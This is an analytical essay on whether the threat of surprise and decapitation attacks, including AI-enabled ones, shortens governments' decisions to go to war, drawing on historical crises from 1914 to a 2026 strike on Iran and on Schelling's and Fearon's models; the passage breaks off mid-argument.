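# Whether the threat of surprise and decapitation attacks shortens decisions to go to war

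## What a decision to go to war is, and the argument for making it in advance

A decision to go to war is a state's political decision to begin or enter armed conflict with another state. Presidents, cabinets and sometimes legislatures make it, and they have usually had time to do so. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days, and more than five months passed between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the Gulf War of 1991. Some lawyers and scholars of strategy now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could shrink that time to almost nothing. An attacker with better surveillance and faster weapons might kill a government, or cut its links to its forces, before the government had decided whether to go to war. A government facing that threat might have to decide in advance, by authorising officers to act without it or by building a machine that acts in its place.

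Something close to the first half of that scenario happened on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the first strikes appeared to land near the offices of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. He was dead by the end of the day. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) listed the defence minister and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards among the other dead, and its analysts could not tell who was ruling the country. Iranian forces nevertheless fired missiles and drones that day at Israel and at US bases in six other countries. This raises the questions of who decided that Iran would fight, who chose its targets, and by what hour somebody had to decide.

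### Interception, return fire and war

The word "response" covers at least three decisions. A crew or a computer shoots down an incoming missile. A ship's captain fires back at an attacker. A government commits the state to war, or to a larger war. The time pressure differs enormously between them, and an argument that works for one may fail for the others.

Machines already do much of the intercepting. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, describe the automated response systems then in service as mostly fixed and defensive, able to react to an incoming threat and limit the harm but not to counter-attack. They give the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships carry against missiles, as an example of such a static system. US policy is permissive here. The governing directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in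 Weapon Systems* (2023), and some autonomous weapons need a senior-level review under it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the exceptions, among them operator-supervised systems that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations. (The text is due for revision: according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.)

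The commander on the spot can decide to return fire. Under the standing rules of engagement issued by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The same rules treat national self-defence separately, as Corn explains in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, describes rules of engagement as a control on the transition from peace to war and a way to keep commanders within national policy when they may be unable to reach higher authority. A captain who has lost contact with Washington can therefore defend the ship without deciding whether the United States is at war.

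Only the government's commitment to go to war is a war-initiation decision. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, criticize scholars and officials for focusing on AI in the conduct of war, such as autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets, and neglecting AI in the choice to fight. Different law also applies to that choice, namely the United Nations Charter's prohibition on force and its exceptions, whereas international humanitarian law governs the conduct of war.

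A government that has been attacked still has to choose how to respond. According to the Institute for the Study of War, by the evening of 28 February Iran had struck at bases across the Gulf but, despite warnings to shipping, had not attacked vessels in the Strait of Hormuz. Its allies Hezbollah and the Houthis had condemned the strikes on Iran but had not joined the fighting. All three still faced an escalation decision, meaning a decision, in a crisis or war, to move to a markedly larger or different use of force.

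The boundary between a decision to return fire and a decision to go to war can blur, because a machine with authority only to return fire could still start a war. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, discusses a newspaper's hypothetical in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet in the snow, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips, his rifle goes off, and the Russian robot detects the shots. If the robot fires back and the Estonians answer, the two governments may be in a war that neither chose. Deeks and colleagues warn that two states that both run self-defence algorithms could likewise be in an armed conflict before either knew it.

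### Surprise, decapitation and delegation

A surprise attack is one whose victim has no usable warning, whether or not there were signs of it. The February attack on Iran seems to fit this definition. Iran had moved missile launchers to its southern coast to prepare for a conflict, and six days before the attack the New York Times reported plans for who would manage the country if Khamenei died. But he seems not to have known when the attack would come. According to US officials whom the Institute for the Study of War cites at second hand, the attackers chose a moment when he was meeting senior officials.

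In a decapitation attack, the attacker tries to kill a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces. The February strikes on Iran's leadership and the Revolutionary Guards' command centres included both kinds of attack. People often fear surprise and decapitation together, but either can happen without the other. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 surprised the United States but left the president and his cabinet unharmed, and an attacker can target leaders in the third year of a war, when an attack is no longer a surprise.

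Predelegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use force under stated conditions. President Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. Iran may be a current case. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 1 March that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given beforehand, as reported in Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). He was explaining an attack on Oman, which had been mediating for Iran, so he had a motive to say this. The Middle East Forum, an advocacy group, doubts his account in *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, because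 Iran fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day, which suggests coordination. But units working from a shared plan might also look coordinated, so the numbers don't show whether they were acting independently.

Devolution passes authority to a successor when its holder is dead or out of reach. Iran's constitution gives the supreme leader's duties to the president, the head of the judiciary and a jurist from the Guardian Council until a clerical assembly elects a new leader. TRT Afrika's *Israel-US strike Iran, Tehran retaliates* (2026) reports that the jurist's seat went to Alireza Arafi the day after the killing. A successor makes a new decision based on current facts and has the full powers of the office, whereas an officer with predelegated authority applies conditions that somebody else wrote, perhaps years earlier.

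An automated war decision is a use of force that begins or widens a war and that a machine triggers without a human decision at the time. One of Deeks's examples in the UVA Law interview is a cyber system that responds to an attack on a military installation by activating implants, placed in the attacker's networks long before, that do physical damage. A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that informs or recommends while a human decides. Research on automated resort to force covers both, and Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* identifies them as the two ways AI could directly influence the choice to go to war.

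### How long a government has

Decision time runs from when leaders learn of a threat to when they order the use of force or decide against it. Available time is how long they have to make a decision and carry it out while it can still serve its purpose. A government has a problem if and only if decision time is longer than available time. A fast attack does not by itself create that problem, because the speed of the incoming weapon may have little to do with how late a useful order can go out.

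Available time ends at the earliest of three moments: when nobody entitled to decide can do so, when the forces can no longer act, and when the act no longer serves its purpose. In symbols,

$$T = \min(t_{\text{decider}},\ t_{\text{forces}},\ t_{\text{purpose}}).$$

A leader's death does not set the last useful moment to give an order if a successor can take over. A gap in authority only delays the decision, unless the forces or the purpose of using them is lost before the gap ends. Because orders take time to carry out, the last useful moment comes somewhat before either is lost.

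International lawyers have a neighbouring idea. Pre-emption means attacking because one believes an enemy attack is imminent, and many states and scholars accept it only where, in the words of the US secretary of state Daniel Webster in 1842, the need leaves "no moment for deliberation". Others, as Deeks and colleagues report, would let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity" before the blow, particularly against cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction. That window is an available time with a legal permission attached. (Preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects the balance of power to worsen later, has no such window measured in minutes.)

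Two cases with invented numbers illustrate how widely the answers can differ. In the first, a missile is heading for a city, and an interceptor can reach the missile only if it is launched within eight minutes of detection. In the second, an attack immediately kills the head of government, and the lawful successor regains contact with the forces six hours later and considers retaliation.

| When each limit arrives (invented numbers) | Interceptor | Retaliation |
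|---|---|---|
| Nobody entitled can decide | not reached: the battery commander is at his post | not reached: a six-hour gap, then a successor |
| Forces can no longer act | after several days | after 40 days |
| Act no longer serves its purpose | after 8 minutes | after 30 days |
| Available time | 8 minutes | 30 days |

Both cases may begin with the same missile in the same minute. In the first, a cabinet could not meet in time to fire the interceptor, but it doesn't need to, because the crew decides whether to intercept. In the second, the successor has lost six of the 720 available hours and can spend the next week finding out who attacked and talking to allies. If the retaliatory forces would survive for only four hours, though, they would be destroyed before the six-hour gap ended, and no lawful order could reach them.

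Minutes may matter in the special case of retaliating against incoming nuclear missiles with forces that might not survive them. The missiles could destroy those forces on arrival, so the order to retaliate might have to go out while the missiles are still in flight.

### The argument for delegation

In the abstract of her paper "Delegating War Initiation to Machines", which UVA Law reproduces, Deeks writes that states may come to regard autonomy in starting force as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other forms of "hyperwar", a term for war at a speed that human decisions cannot match. She is not recommending it; she wants Congress to legislate for strong oversight. But the reasoning that she expects from governments deserves a full statement, and it takes four premises:

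1. An AI-enabled attack could remove the people entitled to decide before they decide.
2. What they would have ordered could not be ordered later.
3. No lesser arrangement preserves the decision.
4. Delegation risks less than it saves.

Therefore a state should delegate the decision in advance, to subordinates or to a machine.

The claim that an attack could remove the people who decide on war depends partly on AI and partly on the buildings and communications those people use. AI has to make a difference to whether an attacker can find leaders, reach them or sever their communications, and the attack has to kill or cut off all of them, or all who hold the authority, before they can act. Killing one person is enough in a state where one person holds the authority and nobody can inherit it.

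The claim that an order could not come later concerns the other two limits on available time, which are how long the forces will survive and how long the order can still achieve its purpose. The claim has to be true of the particular order in question. Showing that the launch of an interceptor cannot wait does not show that a declaration of war cannot wait, so an advocate has to go through the premises separately for each decision that the state might hand over.

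A "lesser arrangement" is any measure that would preserve a human choice at less risk: a longer line of successors, leaders who do not all meet in one place, spare communications, forces that can survive a first strike, or standing orders that permit only defence. The premise is that the state would still be unable to decide even with all of these in place. What counts as a lesser arrangement depends on whether the argument is for delegating to officers or to a machine. Predelegation to officers is the conclusion of the first argument, but the second must treat it as another lesser arrangement and show that it too would fail, so the case for the machine is strictly harder to complete.

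The last premise is a comparison of expected losses. Let $p$ be the chance, over some period, of an attack in which only delegation would get the right order out, and $B$ the value of that order. Let $q$ be the chance over the same period that the delegate uses force wrongly, through a false alarm, a misreading or an enemy's deception, and $C$ the cost when that happens. Add $D$ for deterrence, since an enemy who expects a reply whatever happens to the leaders has less reason to try killing them; Erskine and Miller, who regard automated nuclear use as a terrible idea, grant that in principle it could strengthen deterrence in this way. Delegation then pays if

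$$pB + D > qC.$$

If any of the first three premises is false for a given decision, $p$ is zero and only deterrence remains on the left. Deterrence depends on the enemy knowing, or at least suspecting, that the delegation exists, and Deeks notes that presidential delegations in national security are often classified. On the right, $q$ is above zero every day the delegation is in force, including days when nobody attacks.

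## How long decisions to go to war have taken, and what filled the time

Delegating a decision on war makes sense only for a government that would otherwise run out of time. In the six well-known crises below, governments took between one day and five and a half months to declare war or order the use of force. They spent much of that time moving troops, bargaining with enemies and allies, and asking legislatures and international bodies for permission, rather than making up their minds.

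### Six decisions and their dates

The table gives decision time in days and treats a declaration of war as an order to use force. Korea and the Gulf have two entries each, because the president took a smaller decision first and a larger one later. In all six cases the leaders were alive and in touch with their forces. (The Gulf dates follow Iraqi time; in Washington, the invasion and the first air raids both fell on the evening before.)

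| Case | Leaders learn of it | Order or declaration | Decision time | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary, July 1914 | 28 June 1914 | 28 July: war on Serbia | 30 days | 29 July: shelling of Belgrade; 12 August: invasion |
| United States, Pearl Harbor | 7 December 1941 | 8 December: war on Japan | 1 day | 1 February 1942: first carrier raids |
| United States, Korea | 24 June 1950 | 26 June: air and naval support; 30 June: ground divisions | 2 days; 6 days | 5 July: first ground battle |
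| United States, Cuba | 16 October 1962 | 20–21 October: blockade | 4–5 days | 24 October: blockade in force |
| United States, Gulf | 2 August 1990 | 7 August: troops to Saudi Arabia; 15 January 1991: attack | 5 days; 166 days | 17 January 1991: air war |
| United States, Afghanistan | 11 September 2001 | 17 September: attack unless the Taliban yield | 6 days | 7 October: air strikes |

The United States decided quickly after Pearl Harbor. President Roosevelt heard of the attack shortly before two in the afternoon, Washington time, and signed the declaration of war just after four the next day. He and Congress spent hardly any of those 26 hours deliberating, since Japan had already chosen war and only one member of Congress voted against declaring it. Within five hours of the attack, the navy's chief had ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. But the first carrier raids came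 eight weeks later, and the United States would probably have lost little in the Pacific if Congress had debated for a week. A commander's delay did do harm that day in the Philippines, where much of the American bomber force was still on the ground when Japanese aircraft arrived, about nine hours after the news from Hawaii.

In the Korean War, President Truman took two days to commit aircraft and ships and four more to commit army divisions. Between the two orders, General MacArthur visited the front and reported that the South Korean army could not hold without American troops, which nobody in Washington could have known on the first night. Truman had unusually little to wait for. Occupation troops were nearby in Japan, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council and so could not veto its resolutions, and he never asked Congress to declare war.

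On 11 September 2001, permission to shoot down hijacked airliners was needed within minutes, but Vice President Cheney passed it on after 10:10 a.m., when the last of the four aircraft had already crashed. The decision to attack Afghanistan in response took six days, including a weekend of discussion at Camp David. Another twenty days passed before the bombing began, while the United States delivered an ultimatum, negotiated for bases in Uzbekistan and put together a war plan, because it had none ready.

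### Cuba, October 1962

On the morning of Tuesday 16 October, President Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. His advisers met just before noon and mostly discussed whether to bomb the missiles alone, bomb airfields and anti-aircraft sites as well, or follow the bombing with an invasion. By the end of the meeting Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles, but he had not settled how much else to hit. That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, brought up a blockade as a course between bombing and talking, but it was not the favoured option that day.

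Over the next four days the preference shifted from an air strike to a blockade. New photographs showed more sites, some of them for longer-range missiles, so the list of targets grew. George Ball of the State Department, and then the president's brother Robert, compared an unannounced strike to Pearl Harbor. The president worried that the Soviet Union would respond in Berlin. On Friday, with the Joint Chiefs still pressing for an attack, the advisers split into teams that wrote the rival plans and criticised each other's drafts. President Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday. He confirmed it on Sunday, after the air force general who would have run the strike told him he could not be sure it would destroy every missile.

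The blockade also left Kennedy able to order the strike later, whereas he couldn't have undone a strike. McNamara had argued on the first day that any air strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire. It would have been easy to mistake that deadline, which applied only to an air strike, for a deadline on the whole decision.

Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a very different and much riskier course. He was not a neutral witness, but the recordings of the first day support his claim. The advisers were also lucky that Moscow did not know they had found the missiles, which let them deliberate for six days. A government that has just been bombed can't hide from its attacker that it is deciding how to respond. The Cuban crisis is therefore good evidence that a week of deliberation can change a decision, but weaker evidence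 that a government under attack will have a week.

George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, reports hearing from a high official of the Kennedy administration that two important members of the group still could not cope with the strain and became passive. Their colleagues noticed and took over their duties. Colleagues can step in this way only if they are present and have some hours to notice the problem.

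Kennedy's most telling use of time was to delay a reprisal near the end of the crisis. On 23 October he had approved a plan for the loss of a U-2. If hostile action had clearly brought the aircraft down, he expected a recommendation to retaliate immediately against the anti-aircraft site responsible. He authorized McNamara to decide if Kennedy could not be reached. On the afternoon of Saturday 27 October, news came that a missile had destroyed a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. This met the plan's conditions, and the military wanted to carry it out. Kennedy held back the reprisal at least until the next day. That evening his brother met the Soviet ambassador and privately assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey. On Sunday Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba.

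Soviet officers on the island had fired without asking Moscow, so a reprisal would have hit the Soviet Union for something Khrushchev had not ordered, while he was deciding whether to settle. The plan's condition, clear hostile action, had still been met, and an officer or a machine told to strike back whenever it was met would have done so. Kennedy had kept the final decision for himself or McNamara, so one of them could take into account a negotiation that the planners had not foreseen four days earlier. If Khrushchev had refused to settle, the same restraint might now look like weakness.

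### The Gulf, August 1990 to January 1991

Iraq overran Kuwait in about a day. President George H. W. Bush feared that it might invade Saudi Arabia next, and he quickly decided to send troops there, because troops sent to deter an invasion have to arrive before it. His defence secretary, Dick Cheney, obtained King Fahd's consent on 6 August, and the deployment, which Bush presented as defensive, began the next day.

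The decision to reinforce was separate and took longer. For almost three months the United States built up a force that could protect Saudi Arabia while sanctions put pressure on Iraq. On 30 October Bush decided to nearly double the force so that it could drive the Iraqis out of Kuwait. He announced this on 8 November, two days after the congressional elections.

On 29 November the Security Council authorised "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January. James Baker, the secretary of state, had spent much of the month lining up votes for the resolution. On 9 January he met Iraq's foreign minister in Geneva for a last round of talks, which failed. Congress approved the use of force on 12 January, by 250 to 183 in the House but only 52 to 47 in the Senate. Bush signed the order to attack on 15 January, and the bombing began two days later.

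The five and a half months didn't prevent the war, and many of the senators who voted against it wanted to give sanctions even longer. But the delay allowed time to assemble an army able to win and a coalition willing to fight. On the first afternoon, almost no forces were available to carry out an order to expel Iraq. Waiting also didn't put the goal out of reach, since Kuwait could still be liberated in February 1991.

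### What faster forces would save

If moving armies took up most of the elapsed time, missiles, drones and forces already in position might eliminate most of it. The next table breaks down the time in each case. The activities overlapped, so the entries do not add up to the totals above.

| Case | Deliberating | Moving forces | Negotiating | Obtaining authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1914, Vienna | about three weeks, to the final text of the ultimatum on 19 July | about two weeks, mostly after declaring war | German backing, 5–6 July; ultimatum, 23–25 July | consent of Hungary's prime minister, 14 July |
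| Pearl Harbor | hours | eight weeks, after declaring war | none | one day, Congress |
| Korea | two days, then four more | five days from the order for ground troops to their first battle | almost none | three days, Security Council |
| Cuba | five days | about three days | four days, after the blockade began | one day, Organization of American States |
| Gulf | five days in August; the offensive option by 30 October | more than five months | on and off throughout | Security Council, 29 November; Congress, 12 January |
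| Afghanistan | six days | under four weeks | ultimatum and talks on bases, about two weeks | three days, Congress |

Faster forces would have brought the first battles of 1942 forward by weeks without touching the decision to declare war. They would have saved a day or two over Cuba. In the Gulf they would have saved more, but how much more depends on what else was going on. When activities run side by side, the wait after a decision is set by the slowest of them:

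$$W = \max(F, N, A),$$

where $F$ is the time needed to move forces, $N$ the time spent negotiating and $A$ the time needed to obtain authority. Cutting $F$ to zero shortens the wait only until $N$ or $A$ becomes the longest. In January 1991 all three came to a head within about a week, though some reinforcements were still arriving when the bombing started. That was partly by design, because the Security Council's deadline left time for troops to arrive. With an army already in place, diplomats might have set an earlier date. But they would still have had to win the votes.

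While an army is on the move, its government has time to think, even if it doesn't want it. Faster forces remove that forced delay, so a president who can strike within an hour has time to think only if he chooses to wait. Kennedy chose to wait, although his air force could have attacked within days.

### July 1914 and the feeling of time pressure

More time does not always produce a better decision, and July 1914 is the standard example. A month passed between the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia. Within another week most of the great powers of Europe were fighting. Some historians think the delay did harm, because a quick attack on Serbia while foreign sympathy was fresh might have kept the war local.

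Most of the month's deliberation took place in Vienna and Berlin, though. Austria-Hungary sought German backing on 5 July and overcame the objections of Hungary's prime minister on 14 July. It then withheld its ultimatum until 23 July, when the French president would be leaving St Petersburg and could no longer agree a response with the Russians in person. Other capitals had little idea of what was coming. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) quotes Sir Arthur Nicolson of the British Foreign Office, who early in the crisis expected that "the storm will blow over". Serbia had 48 hours to answer the ultimatum, and a week later Germany gave Russia only 12 hours to answer another.

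Ole Holsti, a political scientist at Stanford, studied how the leaders' sense of time changed as the crisis intensified. He used content analysis, in which coders count statements of defined kinds in documents, to examine the top-level messages in the published diplomatic archives of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. He predicted that as stress rose, leaders would treat time as a more important factor in their decisions and would care more about the immediate than the distant future. He also compared how they saw their own options with how they saw those of allies and enemies, and he tracked the flow of messages.

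To test the prediction about the importance of time, Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal volumes of documents, so the later periods are much shorter. He ranked them by how often the writers treated time as a factor, adjusted for volume, and compared the periods from 29 July to 4 August with the earlier ones. He used the Mann–Whitney $U$, which counts how often a late period ranks below an early one and is zero if every late period outranks every early one. In a later summary, which George quotes, Holsti reported that time pressure became increasingly prominent and that attention shifted to immediate consequences. Leaders also came to see their own alternatives, and those of their allies, as few and shrinking, while they thought the enemy relatively free to choose, so each could feel that somebody else was responsible for stopping the war.

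Leaders really did have less time in the last week, because ultimatums were expiring, and this could explain why they wrote more about it. They might also have been posturing, although Holsti found much the same in the most private documents as in the full set. But a good part of the hurry came from a danger that did not exist. Holsti observes in a footnote that no state in 1914 could deliver a rapid blow that would cripple an enemy's power to retaliate, yet in the final week leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could deliver one and intended to.

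The Baltic fleets are a small example. When the Tsar approved his ministers' minutes on mobilisation on 25 July 1914, he added the words "and Baltic" by hand. No minister pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet would be a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian fleet was no match for the German one, but the Kaiser refused to leave his ships in Norway. He argued that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits within sixteen hours, and cited Port Arthur, where Japan had surprised the Russian fleet in 1904.

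Plans made in advance further limited leaders' choices. Russian generals resisted mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone because they had no plan for it. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff, Moltke, said they could not depart from the plan. Once the Tsar had agreed to general mobilisation, his foreign minister told the responsible general to give his orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the day, so that the Tsar could not change his mind. People made all these decisions, but they arranged matters so that nobody could reverse them, which is also one of the main dangers of delegating to a machine.

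Holsti concludes from this that being able to delay a response may be necessary for restraint, but is not enough. Leaders must also think that waiting is better than acting, and believe that the enemy thinks so too. A state could therefore spend heavily on forces that survive a first strike, and its leaders might still rush if they did not trust those forces or thought the other side was about to act.

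Holsti also cites a view contrary to his own. The sociologist Theodore Abel concluded in 1941 that governments weigh the decision to fight carefully and make it long before war breaks out. That fits Vienna fairly well. It is a much worse fit for the governments that recognized the crisis only in late July, and the victim of a surprise attack is in their position. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) points to another difference between 1914 and crises that ended peacefully. British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents of 1914 played up the desire for power when reporting the other side's statements and played it down when reporting their own side's. Newspapers from the Cuban crisis showed a contrasting pattern. So lack of time was only one of the problems in 1914, and perhaps not the main one.

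Research on stress helps explain why time can be useful but not sufficient. In *Crisis Management*, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) reviewed over a hundred studies for the US Defense Department. They judged it well supported that people who feel more time pressure consider fewer alternatives, decide before they need to and more often choose wrongly. They advised officials to do everything possible to gain more time. Their standard was fairly loose, since a finding could qualify merely by seeming to apply to real decisions. George warns that most laboratory work on stress used students doing simpler tasks, often alone. He describes the general relation between stress and performance as an inverted U, in which moderate stress improves performance and severe stress damages it, with a turning point that varies by person and task.

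George's most useful observation is that people need time to recover from shock, which he doubts a sudden crisis will always allow. They often begin with denial or blame before they turn to the problem. When China entered the Korean War, Truman first blamed his Republican opponents and then dealt with the crisis. George adds that organisations under time pressure tend to apply their contingency plans mechanically, even when the situation differs from the one they planned for. But he also cites detailed studies of several crises in which the quality of decisions held up or even improved. These studies are limited because nobody could measure how stressed the leaders had been.

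### How typical the famous cases are

Historians write about the Cuban missile crisis partly because it lasted long enough to give them many events to describe. A table of famous cases may therefore overstate how long governments usually take to decide whether to go to war. This table also relies heavily on cases from the United States, which may have more time to decide because it has oceans on both sides.

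The natural remedy is a dataset that includes the obscure cases, such as the International Crisis Behavior Project's, which covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021 and 1,131 instances of a state being involved in one. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003) defines a state as being in a foreign policy crisis when its highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a high probability of military hostilities, and "finite time for response". That time can be hours or months, but decision-makers must be aware of a deadline for the situation to count as a crisis.

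The project also records the number of days between leaders perceiving the trigger and making their major response. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the typical interval, but a published distribution is hard to find, and the claim that governments usually take days or weeks still rests on individual cases. The day of the trigger counts as day one, so replies made twenty minutes and ten hours later on the same day are recorded as the same length. A major response can also be a protest or a trade embargo, so anyone studying decisions for war would have to pick out the violent responses and then consult histories to find how many hours each took.

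Research using these data has mostly examined questions other than how long decisions take. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) traced the trigger, the response and the counter-response in 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They studied whether each step was violent, but not how long it took. They do note some indication that the earliest stages are the most volatile, because neither side yet knows the other's red lines. If so, a rule requiring a reply in the first hours forces governments to respond when they understand each other least. *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process* offers a little reassurance that the American cases are not misleading. Its analysis of 895 foreign policy crises found that democracies and other states behave much alike in the initial stages, though they diverge over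 the whole course of a crisis.

Some governments have decided in less than a day whether to fight. In March 1939 Hitler told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that German troops stood ready around Bohemia and Moravia, and Hácha gave in overnight. Denmark's king and ministers stopped resisting within hours of the German invasion on 9 April 1940. Belgium had twelve hours to answer Germany's ultimatum in August 1914, and its government decided that night to fight. These governments were short of time because a much stronger army was at the border or already across it. Giving officers authority beforehand might have prolonged the fighting in Denmark, but it could not have changed the balance of forces.

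Germany attacked Norway on the same morning as Denmark, but a local commander gave the Norwegian government time to respond. The colonel in charge of the Oscarsborg fortress, on the approach to Oslo, opened fire on the leading German warship without waiting for orders and sank it. The delay allowed the king, the cabinet and most of parliament to leave Oslo, and over the next two days the king and his ministers refused Germany's terms.

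## Whether fear of surprise makes states attack first

Besides delegation, a government that expects to respond too late to a surprise attack has the option of attacking first. Its enemy may then become more willing to attack because it expects a pre-emptive attack. If these fears reinforced each other, better means of surprise would hurry decisions on both sides and could lead to a war that neither government wanted. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly when this should happen, but it has happened much less often than people tend to assume.

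### Schelling's burglar

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who turned to nuclear strategy, wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* for the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. In it, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations of each other. In his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks he is about to shoot, and so on. If shooting first gives an advantage, each further layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to shoot.

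To test whether the layers add up, Schelling gave each side a value of 1 for peace and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets $h$, and its victim gets $-h$. In his example $h$ is 0.5, so even a perfect surprise attack is worse than peace and neither side has a basic reason to start. He then supposed that each side has some probability $P$ of attacking when it should not, because its leader is irrational or secretly prefers war, or because somebody makes a mistake. Both sides know these probabilities.

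Suppose state A is deciding whether to attack B, which means to hold back but will attack anyway with probability $P$. If A attacks, it gets $h$ when B holds back and 0 when B attacks too, which is worth $(1-P)h$ on average. If A waits, it gets 1 when B holds back and $-h$ when B attacks. Waiting is better when

$$(1-P) - Ph > (1-P)h, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad P < 1-h.$$

When $h$ is 0.5, A should wait as long as the probability $P$ of an unprovoked attack by B is below 0.5. At $P = 0.2$, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, but at $P = 0.6$, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2.

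Each side may also fear that the other will attack out of fear. If $P$ is 0.2 on both sides, A calculates that it should wait. A knows that B can make the same calculation, so A has no reason to think that B will attack out of fear, and further layers of suspicion don't change this. If B's $P$ is 0.6, A attacks, and B, foreseeing this, attacks as well. Schelling found that the chance of war either stays at the basic risk of an unprovoked attack or jumps to certainty, rather than building up gradually as he had expected. He got the same result when he let the players move in turn.

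When a state delegates authority to use force in advance, the officer or machine that holds it may use it wrongly, and the enemy has to count that risk as part of $P$. If surprise brings only a modest gain, the risk would have to be very large to make the enemy attack. But if $h$ is 0.95, a risk of one in twenty is enough. A state that delegates because it fears a very effective first strike could therefore give its enemy a reason to launch one.

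A state can also gain by being bad at surprise attacks. In the case where B's $P$ is 0.6, if A cannot achieve surprise, attacking brings it 0 whatever B does. Waiting is still worth 0.1, so A waits. B can see this and no longer needs to strike in self-defence, so both do better than if both attacked. Schelling compares the two states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

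### When the fear does feed on itself

Schelling did find conditions in which fear builds up. One is nervousness. When an armed householder confronts an armed burglar, and fright makes the burglar's trigger finger less steady, the householder becomes more frightened, which frightens the burglar further. Each becomes more likely to shoot without meaning to. A committee can behave similarly even if all its members are rational. They tolerate different amounts of danger, so more of them vote to attack as the threat rises, and the outcome may depend on who attends.

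The most relevant case for governments is a faulty warning system, which can miss an attacking aircraft or mistake a seagull for one. On a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will retaliate on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its enemy is then in more danger and may also start to act on weaker evidence.

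Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that a crisis raises A's chance of a mistaken attack by one percentage point, and that each side adds half a point to its own risk for every point the other adds. B adds 0.5, A adds another 0.25, B another 0.125, and A's total increase levels off at about 1.33 points. If each side added more than a point for every point, the increases would get larger instead of smaller. (These numbers are invented, but the condition is Schelling's: the two rates of reaction, multiplied together, must come to less than one.)

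Both sides would be safer if both made their warning systems less sensitive. They would struggle to enforce such an agreement, though, because sensitivity depends largely on how long someone will wait to be sure an attack is real, and an inspector cannot see that by looking at a radar station. A government could also promise that its standing orders or software allow firing only on very strong evidence, but its enemy could not verify this.

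Political scientists still disagree about how far fear of surprise could drive rational governments to attack first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that Robert Powell denied in 1989 that any such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. Schelling's basic model comes close to the same conclusion. Although he is associated with the idea of a spiral of fear, his spiral needs nerves, divided committees or unreliable warnings to start, all of which real governments have.

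### Fearon's condition for peace

James Fearon, a political scientist, asked more generally why two states would fight when war damages both and they could instead agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce. A large first-strike advantage is one possible answer. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Unlike Schelling's burglar, each would attack even if he felt safe. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. The prospect of dealing with each other again doesn't help either, because the one who is shot won't be alive to punish the other for breaking his promise.

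To state this as a condition, suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A wins a war with probability $p_f$ if A strikes first, and with a lower probability $p_s$ if B does. War causes losses of $c_A$ to A and $c_B$ to B, in the same units as the prize. A peaceful settlement gives A a share $x$ and B the rest.

A can always attack first and expect $p_f - c_A$, so it will keep to a settlement only if $x$ is at least that much. B can attack first and expect $1 - p_s - c_B$, so its share, $1 - x$, must be at least that much, which means that $x$ can be no more than $p_s + c_B$. A share that satisfies both exists only if $p_f - c_A \le p_s + c_B$, or

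$$p_f - p_s \le c_A + c_B.$$

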